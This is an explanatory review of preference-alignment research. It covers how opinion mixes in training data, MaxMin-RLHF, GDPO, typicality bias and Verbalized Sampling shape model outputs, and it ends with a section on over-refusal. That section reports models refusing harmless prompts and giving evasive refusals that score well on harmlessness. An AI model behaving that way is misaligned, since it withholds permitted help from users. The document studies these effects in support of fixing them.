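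Another test shows that a preference for certain numbers can carry over to unrelated questions. The models filled the blank in each sentence by choosing one of two numbered options. Two models trained on opposite religious mixtures differed by up to 65 percentage points in how often they chose "1". The Evangelical answer has the higher number on 67% of the covered religion questions, so a tendency to choose high numbers would look like agreement with Evangelicals. The results on uncovered questions are therefore weak evidence that a model generalised the opinions themselves.

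### Reasoning before answering

In a second version of the experiment, the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote examples of reasoning that supported each group's answer. Under GRPO, the models produced their own reasoning.

On covered questions, the models' agreement with each group then matched that group's share of the examples almost exactly. When 70% of the examples favoured one group, the models gave that group's answer about 70% of the time. Amplification was slightly negative in the sequences that ended in DPO.

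However, confidence stayed near 1 for every mixture, meaning that once the model had written its reasoning, it gave almost all the probability to one answer. The proportions held across questions, but the test doesn't show whether they also held for repeated answers to the same question. Liu and colleagues always took the most probable next token when generating the reasoning, so each model produced only one line of reasoning per question. Sampling several might have led to different answers.

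### Restoring balance after a preference is learned

An obvious way to correct a model that leans towards one group is to train it further on balanced data. Liu and colleagues tested this with eleven Llama models that had learned party opinions through SFT and whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They trained each model further on each of the eleven mixtures.

The table covers the two models that had learned from only one party's answers. It shows what share of the new data had to be opposing answers to bring agreement with Democrats to about 0.5 (between 0.4 and 0.6).

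| Further training | Model trained only on Republican answers | Model trained only on Democratic answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50% Democratic | 50% Republican |
| DPO | 70% Democratic | between 60% and 70% Republican |
| GRPO | not reached even at 100% | 80% or more Republican |

A second round of SFT removed the preference in every case. For all eleven starting points and all three base models, agreement crossed 0.5 when the new mixture was between 40% and 60%.

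The three losses explain much of the difference. The SFT loss on 50 to 50 data is lowest when the model gives each answer half the probability, whatever its earlier preference. DPO measures changes from a reference model, which in this experiment was a copy of the leaning model. When the labels are split evenly, the DPO loss is lowest if the odds between the two answers don't change, so minimizing it preserves the model's existing preference.

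The odds formula also gives the share of opposing labels that DPO needs. If the model favours one answer by $R$ to 1, an opposing share $q$ brings the odds back to even when

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=R^{\beta}$$

At $\beta=0.1$, offsetting a preference of 99 to 1 takes 61% opposing labels, and offsetting a preference of 5,000 to 1 takes about 70%. The measured values for DPO are in this range.

GRPO had no KL penalty in these runs, so training did not penalize the model for moving away from a reference model. But if the reward goes to each group's answer half the time, both answers receive the same reward on average, and training does not favor either one. Unbalanced data favors one answer, but this can change the model only when the eight sampled answers differ, because identical answers all receive the same reward and none is above average.

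Suppose a model gives the Republican answer to a two-option question with 99% probability. Liu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which raises that probability to 99.9%, so all eight sampled answers agree about 99% of the time. The model would therefore rarely learn from the Democratic answer, even if that answer earned the reward every time it was sampled.

Sequences with both DPO and GRPO were often harder to rebalance. When GRPO came last, no mixture restored balance for 4 of the 11 Llama starting points, 5 for Qwen and 8 for OLMo. When DPO came last, the counts were 3, 7 and 0. But these models had learned the preference in two stages before the attempt to remove it, so the comparison with shorter sequences is not entirely fair.

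Liu and colleagues also used a learning rate 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO and GRPO, which weakens the comparison. Some of SFT's success may come from larger training steps, although raising DPO's rate would not change what its loss favours on balanced data.

A model that seems rebalanced or reversed may still keep the old preference in its weights. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that had learned Republican answers through SFT and then Democratic ones through DPO, and removed half of the change DPO had made to the weights. Of the answers that had matched the Democrats, 94% switched to the Republican answer. In the same test on models reversed by a second round of SFT instead of DPO, 38% switched. DPO had apparently suppressed the Republican answers without erasing them.

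Preferences also passed to other models through ordinary training data. Liu and colleagues had opinion-trained Llama models answer mathematics, general knowledge and sentence-completion questions, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models leaned slightly towards their teacher's group. On covered questions, the average gap between smaller models whose teachers were trained on opposite groups was 1.5 to 5.6 percentage points, compared with 63 points between the teachers.

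None of these models had more than about 8 billion parameters. The tests measured their opinions only as choices from a short list of options, and results might differ for written replies. The experiment also represents each group by a single answer to each question, although the two parties' distributions of responses are similar on many questions. If 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans choose an option, treating it as the Democratic answer makes the parties look much further apart than they are.

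### A single reward model for unequal groups

The training examples in Liu and colleagues' datasets do not identify whose opinion they express. Developers who know which labels came from the same person or group can do more than adjust the overall mixture. For example, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model must misrepresent at least some groups, and they train a separate one for each group.

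Suppose 80% of raters belong to group A, which picks coffee over tea 90% of the time, and 20% belong to group B, which picks coffee 10% of the time. A reward model trained on everyone's labels learns the average rate of choosing coffee, 74%. That is 16 percentage points below group A's rate and 64 points above group B's, so the error is four times as large for the smaller group.

Their lower bound generalises this calculation. Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters of the reward model that fits the whole population and $\phi_u^*$ those of the model that fits group $u$, whose share of the raters is $\eta_u$. Then

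$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

$\epsilon$ measures how far the group's preferences are from the other groups' preferences. With two groups, it is the distance between their choice probabilities, which is 0.8 in the example. $D$ limits the size of the features from which the reward model computes its score. The proof assumes that the score is a linear function of those features.

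More data from the same population can't remove this error, because the bound already assumes unlimited labels. A second theorem covers the language model trained on the reward. The model's shortfall for a group also has a lower bound that rises as the group's share falls. Both bounds show the direction of the effect better than its size. When a group shrinks from 20% of the raters to 1%, the factor $1-\eta_u$ rises only from 0.80 to 0.99.

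Chakraborty and colleagues first tested this with GPT-2 and film reviews. The preferred review was the more positive one in 80% of the training pairs and the shorter one in the other 20%. Ordinary RLHF with one reward model produced very positive reviews, but they were longer than the minority who preferred short reviews wanted.

They then trained reward models for a larger model, Tulu2-7B, on labels from GPT-4, which acted as raters with two opposing preferences. The first two columns of results below show the reward model's accuracy on one such pair of preferences. The last two show the trained language model's win rate against the original Tulu2-7B, averaged over three such pairs.

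| Majority to minority ratio | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Most of the damage to the reward model had occurred by the time one group was twice the size of the other. At that ratio, the reward model predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than chance. At 10:1, the trained model won only 45% of comparisons against the original model when judged by the minority's preferences, so the minority would have been better off with the original.

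### Raising the lowest-scoring group

MaxMin-RLHF first sorts raters into groups. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's labels. It then retrains each reward model on the labels from its assigned raters and repeats both steps. In the Tulu experiment, every rater was in the correct group after four rounds.

The language model then trains against all of these reward models. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the model to raise that group's score. In the film review experiment, this produced reviews that were both positive and short.

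To do this, developers must know which labels came from the same rater, choose the number of groups in advance, and have reward scores that are comparable between groups. They don't need to know anyone's party or religion. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so an arbitrary constant can affect which group appears worst off.

The table's last row makes MaxMin-RLHF look better than the evidence warrants. Chakraborty and colleagues say they trained its reward models on two groups of equal size, so the 1:1 row is the closest comparison. From that row to the last, the second group's win rate rises from 52.9% to 57.2% and the first group's from 55.2% to 56.6%. With only 50 test prompts for each pair of preferences, gains this small could be due to chance.

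Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested the method with much smaller minorities and found a weakness. A separate reward model for 1% of the raters has only 1% of the labels to learn from, so the algorithm may raise an inaccurate score. When they repeated the film review experiment with MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups' results were roughly equal only once the minority reached about 20%.

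Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns a common set of features from everyone's labels and fits only the weights on those features separately for each group. They tested it on film reviews and school mathematics. For film reviews, both groups valued short text, but only the minority also wanted the reviews to be positive. For mathematics, both groups valued correct answers, but the minority wanted detailed explanations. The scores below measure how well the finished model met the minority's preferences.

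| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The same approach reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics when it used the true scores instead of learned ones, so both methods left room for improvement. Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF was better at minority shares of 15% and 20%. SharedRep-RLHF requires developers to know each rater's group, although they could estimate it with MaxMin-RLHF's sorting step. The tests also favoured sharing features, because the groups were designed to have some preferences in common.

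### Matching the distribution of opinions

A short, positive review can satisfy both groups, but no single answer satisfies people who disagree about a policy. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduces Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), a method for training a model to express different opinions in the proportions found in a population.

The experiment used survey questions about global issues, with answers from people in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into short dialogues with a reply for each opinion. The chosen replies followed the survey proportions, while the rejected replies expressed opinions picked at random. The fine-tuned models were GPT-2 Large (0.8 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion).

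Yao and colleagues first examined how ordinary DPO affected the most and least common opinions. They tracked the reward margin, which is $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of the chosen reply over the rejected one since DPO began. The margin rose when the most common opinion was the chosen reply. When the least common opinion was chosen, the margin stayed negative and kept falling, which means training was making that opinion less likely relative to the rejected reply.

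A negative margin can be correct. If 80% of people prefer one reply to another, the Bradley–Terry margin for the less popular reply should be −1.39. As in the earlier 80 to 20 example, the harm comes from the small $\beta$. The distance between the model's opinions and the survey is therefore better evidence than a negative margin. The Jensen–Shannon distances are listed below, where 0 means identical distributions.

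| Country and model | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, GPT-2 Large | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| United States, Pythia-2.8B | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan, GPT-2 Large | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| Pakistan, Pythia-2.8B | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa, GPT-2 Large | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| South Africa, Pythia-2.8B | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

In all six cases, the model was further from the survey after DPO than after SFT. The chosen replies followed the survey proportions, so the training objective distorted proportions that were correct in the data.

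GDPO separates the choice of an opinion from the writing of a reply. The model first produces a label $b$ for an opinion, such as "very bad job", and then a reply $y$ that expresses it:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_b p(b\mid x)\,p(y\mid b,x)$$

One part of the loss moves the label probabilities $p(b\mid x)$ towards the survey proportions. The other part is DPO with the label added to the prompt. A critical reply is then judged only as an expression of a critical opinion, so supporters and critics no longer contradict each other on the same pair. With this change, reward margins rose for both the most common and the least common opinions.

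Yao and colleagues also trained with each part of the loss alone. The first part greatly narrowed the gap to the survey, while the second did little to narrow it. The method's main advantage therefore comes from stating the desired proportions explicitly.

One survey question asked how well the European Union had responded to climate change. Most respondents (56%) chose "somewhat good job", and 8% chose "very bad job". In Yao and colleagues' example, GDPO produced a strongly critical reply. A well-calibrated model should do this about one time in twelve, so one such reply is weak evidence. However, the measured distances suggest that minority opinions did become more accurately represented.

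However, users read the reply, which often didn't match the label. GPT-4o judged that the reply contained the labelled opinion in only 47% to 63% of GDPO's outputs, depending on the country and model, compared with 36% to 47% of DPO's. Correct proportions among the labels therefore don't guarantee correct proportions among the replies. For example, a model could choose "very bad job" exactly 8% of the time and then write a neutral reply.

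GDPO works without data on who the raters are, but it requires data on which opinion each reply expresses and how common each opinion is in the population. Most preference datasets contain neither, and Yao and colleagues suggest using another model to infer the opinions. GDPO also requires a separate model for each population, in this case American, Pakistani and South African.

MaxMin-RLHF and GDPO would treat a small minority very differently. Suppose coffee drinkers and tea drinkers each give their own drink a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. A model trained with MaxMin-RLHF would suggest each drink half the time, whether tea drinkers are 20% of the population or 1%, because that gives both groups the same average score and any other split would lower one group's. A model trained with GDPO would suggest tea 20% or 1% of the time, matching tea drinkers' share of the population.

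### When the model knows the user's group

A model given information about which group a user belongs to doesn't have to divide its answers between groups. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) adapts GRPO to this case. Its prompts include information about the user, and training needs a group label for each user, which can come from clustering people with similar histories.

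Ordinary GRPO compares each reward with the other rewards in the same batch of answers. Wang and colleagues argue that this favours common preferences, because some groups are harder to please and their rewards are lower or noisier. Their version compares a reward $R$ with the past rewards for the same group, using their mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$:

$$\tilde A=\frac{R-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

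This also provides a training signal when every sampled answer earns the same reward, because the answers are still judged better or worse than usual for that group. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal from such a batch, which is why strong preferences were so hard to reverse in Liu and colleagues' experiment. If all the answers are worse than usual, training makes them all less likely, although it doesn't identify a better one.

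The improvement was small when Qwen3-8B had to pick which of four films a user would watch next. Accuracy was 65.8% with the new version and 63.8% with ordinary GRPO. These are averages over all users, so they don't show whether people with unusual tastes gained more than others.

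## Raters who prefer familiar text

Labels can favour one class of answer even when raters think all the candidates are equally good. Someone who finds two jokes equally funny still has to pick one. If most people then pick the joke that sounds more familiar, the labels will favour familiar jokes across the dataset. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference for familiar text typicality bias and argues that it is a major reason why trained models repeat themselves.

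They start from findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have met before and to believe text that is easy to read. As a measure of familiarity, they use the probability that a pretrained model gives an answer, because such a model has learned from an enormous amount of ordinary writing. Leaving out a noise term that does not affect the result, the reward learned from these raters is

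$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to familiarity (earlier sections used the same letter for other quantities). Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

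Equally good answers have the same exponential factor, so the only difference between them is the reference probability raised to a power. Any power above 1 makes common answers more common and rare answers rarer. Suppose the reference model tells three equally good jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time:

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No typicality bias | 60%, 30%, 10% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| α = 0.57 | 72%, 24%, 4% | 99%, 1%, 0.0006% |

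The exponent in the bottom right cell is 6.7. Zhang and colleagues stress the data as the cause of lost variety, while Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty. In this example, a severe loss requires both biased data and a weak penalty. Without the bias, equally good jokes keep their original shares at any $\beta$, and with a strong penalty the bias does only moderate damage.

### How much raters favour the familiar

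The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, where people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the answer rated more helpful was also more probable under a large pretrained model. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. With Llama, a familiarity gap of one standard deviation gave the more familiar answer a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

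But this estimate does not fit the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity as the average log-probability per token, and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of $L$ tokens, the exponent should be $1+\alpha/(\beta L)$, which equals 6.7 only for single-token answers. If the three jokes were each 200 tokens long, the exponent would be 1.03 and their shares would barely change, to 60.7%, 29.7% and 9.6%.

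The bias can still do harm because training can amplify a 59% win rate. Suppose a model writes conventional and unusual stories equally often, and the conventional ones are more familiar by one standard deviation. At $\beta=0.1$, training turns the raters' odds of 1.42 to 1 in favor of conventional stories into 33 to 1, and unusual stories fall from 50% to 3% of the model's output. Someone who asked for ten stories would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one unusual one.

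### Familiar or just clear?

The answers in each pair had equal correctness ratings but could differ in clarity, tone and length. Well-organised prose is both easier to predict and more helpful than clumsy prose. If this overlap explains much of $\alpha$, the raters were judging quality, and a developer who removed the familiarity term from the reward would get worse writing. A fit that also held clarity and length equal would be a better test of bias.

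Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in four other preference datasets, where the preferred answer was the more probable one about 54% to 62% of the time. But these comparisons did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so the comparisons aren't direct evidence about human taste.

The formula also simplifies training by using the pretrained model both to measure familiarity and as the reference model. Developers usually start preference training from a supervised fine-tuned model, and the sharpening then depends on how much the pretrained and fine-tuned models favour the same answers. Like the earlier formulas, the formula describes the optimum, which real training may not reach.

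### Reward models and equally good answers

Typicality bias is one reason a reward model might give different scores to answers that people like equally. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how well automatic scores match human ratings on open-ended prompts from real chats. They collected 15 answers to each of 50 prompts and had 25 people rate every answer from 1 to 5. They also collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers. With 25 labels per item, they could tell a near tie from a clear preference.

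Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with scores from six reward models and four language models acting as judges. The correlation fell substantially when they kept either only answers of similar quality or only answers on which people disagreed. They conclude that these systems fail to recognise when different answers are equally good.

Some of that drop would occur even with a good judge. Suppose a judge's scores equal true quality plus random error, and correlate with quality at 0.7. If we keep only a set of answers whose quality has half the standard deviation, the correlation falls to 0.44, even though the judge's errors are no larger.

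The size of the gaps matters more for preference training than the correlation does. At $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 0.5 between two equally good answers multiplies the odds of the favored one by about 148, whether the gap comes from a preference for familiar text or from random error.

The study also used 56 language models to measure how predictable each answer was. Predictability, too, matched human ratings less well among answers of similar quality, which seems to conflict with the idea that raters use familiarity to choose between equally good answers. However, selecting answers with similar ratings also removes much of any effect familiarity had on those ratings, so this result can't settle whether they do.

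The "hivemind" in the title refers to a separate finding, that different models often give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and saw two main groups in a plot of the results, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) labelled the metaphors in 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the responses, thieves in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%, followed by many rarer images.

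Schaeffer and colleagues also question the similarity scores behind the broader finding. Jiang and colleagues treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20% to 32% of pairs of responses that expressed different ideas to the same prompt also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so the models do seem to repeat ideas, though less than the raw scores suggest. Neither study has a reliable sample of human answers for comparison, and people might also compare time to a river very often, since they have done so since antiquity.

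### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks the model for five possible responses, each with a probability, and can also ask for responses with probabilities below a threshold such as 10%. A model that always gives its most probable output would respond to a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but if asked for five jokes with probabilities, it would produce a list, which has room for less typical ones.

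They prove that such a list could reproduce the pretrained model's distribution exactly if it contained every answer with the right probability. The proof does not show that real models write such lists, but one test was encouraging. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over the 50 US states, the average of ten replies was close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When asked for one state at a time, models kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas.

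On poems, stories and jokes, the method raised an automatic diversity score to 1.6 to 2.1 times its level under ordinary prompting. That score uses the same kind of text similarity as the hivemind study, so it may partly reflect changes in wording rather than ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested more creative prompts, measured diversity rose sharply, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could have been chance.

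Human ratings are therefore better evidence. People compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of answers | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

In one example, direct requests for a joke about drinking kept producing variations of the same pun about scientists and atoms, while Verbalized Sampling produced unrelated jokes. But in the ratings for jokes, asking for a plain list without probabilities gave almost all of the improvement. Asking for probabilities as well made more difference for poems and stories.

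Verbalized Sampling prompts, which ask the model for probabilities along with its answers, may not help at all with simple factual lists. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested questions with many valid answers, allowing up to 100 answers each. A plain request for all the answers gave coverage of 92% with Llama 8B and 93% with GPT-4o, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt gave 89% and 78%. Some of this difference is due to the original prompt placing its instructions in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Moving the request for probabilities into the user's message raised coverage to 94% and 87%.

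Zhang and colleagues also found a practical use for the extra variety. They had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions, then trained smaller models on the questions and worked solutions. Before this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. Training raised the average to 36.1% with questions from Verbalized Sampling and 34.3% with questions from plain lists, but lowered it to 30.6% with the repetitive questions requested one at a time.

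The method uses more compute, because the model writes several answers when the user may need only one. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and smaller models sometimes wrote worse answers.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Verbalized Sampling relies on a model being better at describing a range of answers than at producing that range over repeated requests. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured this gap in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to output A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, one letter per request. It output A all 200 times. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of replies. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of replies.

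Error here is the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions identical. Across five tasks, eight ways of requesting one sample at a time had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52, even with step-by-step reasoning. Asking for the whole distribution or for a list of examples cut the error to 0.03.

That contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt gave the target and the model only needed to restate it. A test on opinion surveys is more informative. Jang and colleagues compared the model's answers to 100 OpinionQA questions with the real survey results. Researchers usually describe an imaginary respondent, ask a model for that person's answer, and repeat this for many respondents.

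| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| 100 imaginary respondents, one request each | 0.46 |
| The same, with respondents matched to the real sample | 0.48 |
| 100 imaginary respondents, with varied prompts | 0.36 |
| One request for the whole distribution | 0.22 |

The imaginary respondents varied too little. In a smaller test that repeated each request 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of the pairs of respondent and question. Asking the model to describe the distribution of answers instead halved the error, and was still more accurate on the 25 questions where its descriptions were worst (an error of 0.34 against 0.49). On these surveys, Verbalized Sampling performed about as well as Jang and colleagues' request for a distribution.

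For simulations that need a separate answer from each imaginary person, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description between requests. This produced the 0.36 in the table. It also brought the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real one, so the added variation was not just noise.

Raising the temperature helped much less. In some of the tests with a stated target, the top answer led the second by 14 nats, so even at the maximum temperature of 2, the second answer would appear only about once in 1,100 replies.

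### Where in training the variety disappears

If raters' preference for familiar text were the main cause, most of the loss should occur during preference training. Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 have published intermediate versions, which allow a rough check. The table shows the diversity of Tulu 3's poems, measured by Zhang and colleagues, and OLMo 2's sampling error, measured by Jang and colleagues.

| Stage | Tulu 3, diversity of poems | OLMo 2, sampling error |
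|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 45.4% | 0.24 |
| After SFT | 20.8% | 0.32 |
| After DPO | 10.8% | 0.41 |

Tulu lost about 25 points of diversity in SFT and 10 in DPO. OLMo's error rose by about the same amount in each stage. SFT uses no preference labels, so typicality bias in those labels can't explain the losses there. Jang and colleagues also found a large increase in sampling error in a Mistral model whose published training was SFT alone. The stages build on each other, so these figures don't isolate the effect of DPO, but they suggest that biased preferences add to a narrowing that begins in SFT.

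SFT does not have to make a model's answers less varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small models on human answers to three large surveys. They measured how similar two answers to the same question tended to be, for each model and for people. Before fine-tuning, the typical similarity in three of the four models was 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. With enough human data, all four came close to the human level. On programming exercises, some models started out more varied than people and others less varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

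This kind of retraining can add answers that a model lacks, whereas a new prompt can only elicit answers it can still produce. After DPO, Verbalized Sampling recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity on the Tulu poems, compared with 24% for ordinary prompting. An application could use this method without involving the user, by requesting five answers and showing one at random. If preference training had removed a class of answers so thoroughly that it no longer appeared even in such lists, developers would need new examples of it. Large samples of human answers exist for surveys and programming exercises, but rarely for the open-ended requests people make in everyday chats.

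## Safety data in which refusal usually wins

In most of the cases so far, the winning and losing answers were responses to the same prompt. Safety training can also remove good answers to prompts that its data never contained. Refusing is right for almost every dangerous-sounding prompt in the data, so the model may also refuse harmless requests that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). In this problem, which researchers call over-refusal, the minority acceptable response is an ordinary helpful answer.

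### Raters who rewarded evasion

Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran into this problem early. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes models that gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. These models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

The researchers collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. On prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, a model could probably get a very good score just by recognising the prompt and replying "I can't answer that", which takes less skill than being helpful. After training, the model's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, so it did little to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

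The labels made this worse because, in the provocative conversations, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies so that they could keep probing the model's weaknesses. The model could therefore learn which replies to avoid, but little about excellent ones, such as a reply that explains the danger and tries to dissuade the user. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, without changing the training objective.

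Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) stated the cause more directly in *Constitutional AI*, writing that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. After one objectionable message, the earlier assistant could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They aimed for an assistant that explains its objections, and replaced the human labels about harm with a language model's judgements, based on a short list of written principles. They also told the people comparing the finished models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which may partly explain the new assistant's good ratings.

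### How refusal spreads between prompts

Over-refusal can arise without biased raters. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used supervised fine-tuning, with no preference pairs, to train three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts. Every harmful prompt was paired with a refusal, though refusals made up less than 5% of all examples. After training, the two larger models replied safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but refusal rates on harmless prompts that sounded harmful exceeded 20%.

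Lu and colleagues explain this by measuring how far training on one prompt affects another. Let $z(x)$ be the model's scores for every possible first token of its reply to prompt $x$. The first token largely settles whether the reply will be a refusal. For two prompts $x$ and $x'$, they compute

$$K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

Each gradient measures how the scores would change if each of the model's weights $\theta$ changed slightly. $K$ is large when the scores for both prompts depend strongly on the same weights. Dividing the overall size of $K$ by the size of $K(x',x')$ gives a ratio. A ratio near 1 means that a training step on $x$ can move the scores for $x'$ about as much as a step on $x'$ itself.

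In a test with 25 prompts of each kind, similarity was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sounded harmful. It stayed high throughout training, so ordinary fine-tuning did not teach the model to separate the two groups.

Refusal starts to spread early in training and can reach prompts that don't sound dangerous. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. Lu and colleagues tested their models by always taking the most probable token, so a model with a 10% chance of refusing could pass their test but would still refuse one time in ten when its replies were sampled randomly.

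Their measure has a gap, because an overall size has no sign. It shows that training on a harmful prompt can move the scores for a harmless one, but not in which direction. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, supply the direction. Let $g_{\mathrm{refuse}}$ and $g_{\mathrm{help}}$ be the gradients of the loss for refusing a harmless prompt and for helping with it, and let $g_{\mathrm{harm}}$ be the combined gradient from the harmful examples. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful examples changes the log-odds of refusing the harmless prompt by about

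$$\eta\,\big\langle g_{\mathrm{refuse}}-g_{\mathrm{help}},\; g_{\mathrm{harm}}\big\rangle$$

Training on harmful examples makes refusal more likely if their gradient aligns more closely with refusing than with helping. Llama-2-7B-Chat showed this imbalance. The gradients from different harmful prompts also resembled each other, so their effects added up, while the gradients from harmless prompts pointed in many directions. A model can therefore over-refuse even if every label is correct and the training data includes helpful answers to dangerous-sounding prompts.

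### Separating the prompts first

Lu and colleagues' remedy, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), adds a stage before the usual safety fine-tuning. This stage uses 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 500 truly harmful ones to adjust the model's earlier layers so that its internal vectors for the two groups move apart.

The table compares DCR with standard safety training and with a version that adds the same 250 harmless prompts to the fine-tuning data. The harmless test prompts come from OR-Bench, a separate collection of 1,319 dangerous-sounding requests.

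| Model and measure | Standard | Harmless prompts added | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmless prompts answered | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safe replies to harmful prompts | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless prompts answered | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safe replies to harmful prompts | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, harmless prompts answered | 59% | 59% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, safe replies to harmful prompts | 93% | 91% | 91% |

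Most of DCR's gain probably came from how it used the harmless prompts, since simply adding them to the fine-tuning data (middle column) helped only one model. DCR also substantially reduced the measured similarity between the two groups. That measurement is better evidence than the accompanying theorem, which shows only that DCR lowers an upper limit on the similarity. However, the extra stage made general answers somewhat worse. When another language model compared such answers from the two larger models, it rated DCR's better than the standard version's only 46% of the time.

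### Harmless words in harmful prompts

A harmful prompt usually contains many harmless words, and a model trained to refuse the prompt may learn to refuse in response to those words. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* by having GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training prompts while keeping the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally.

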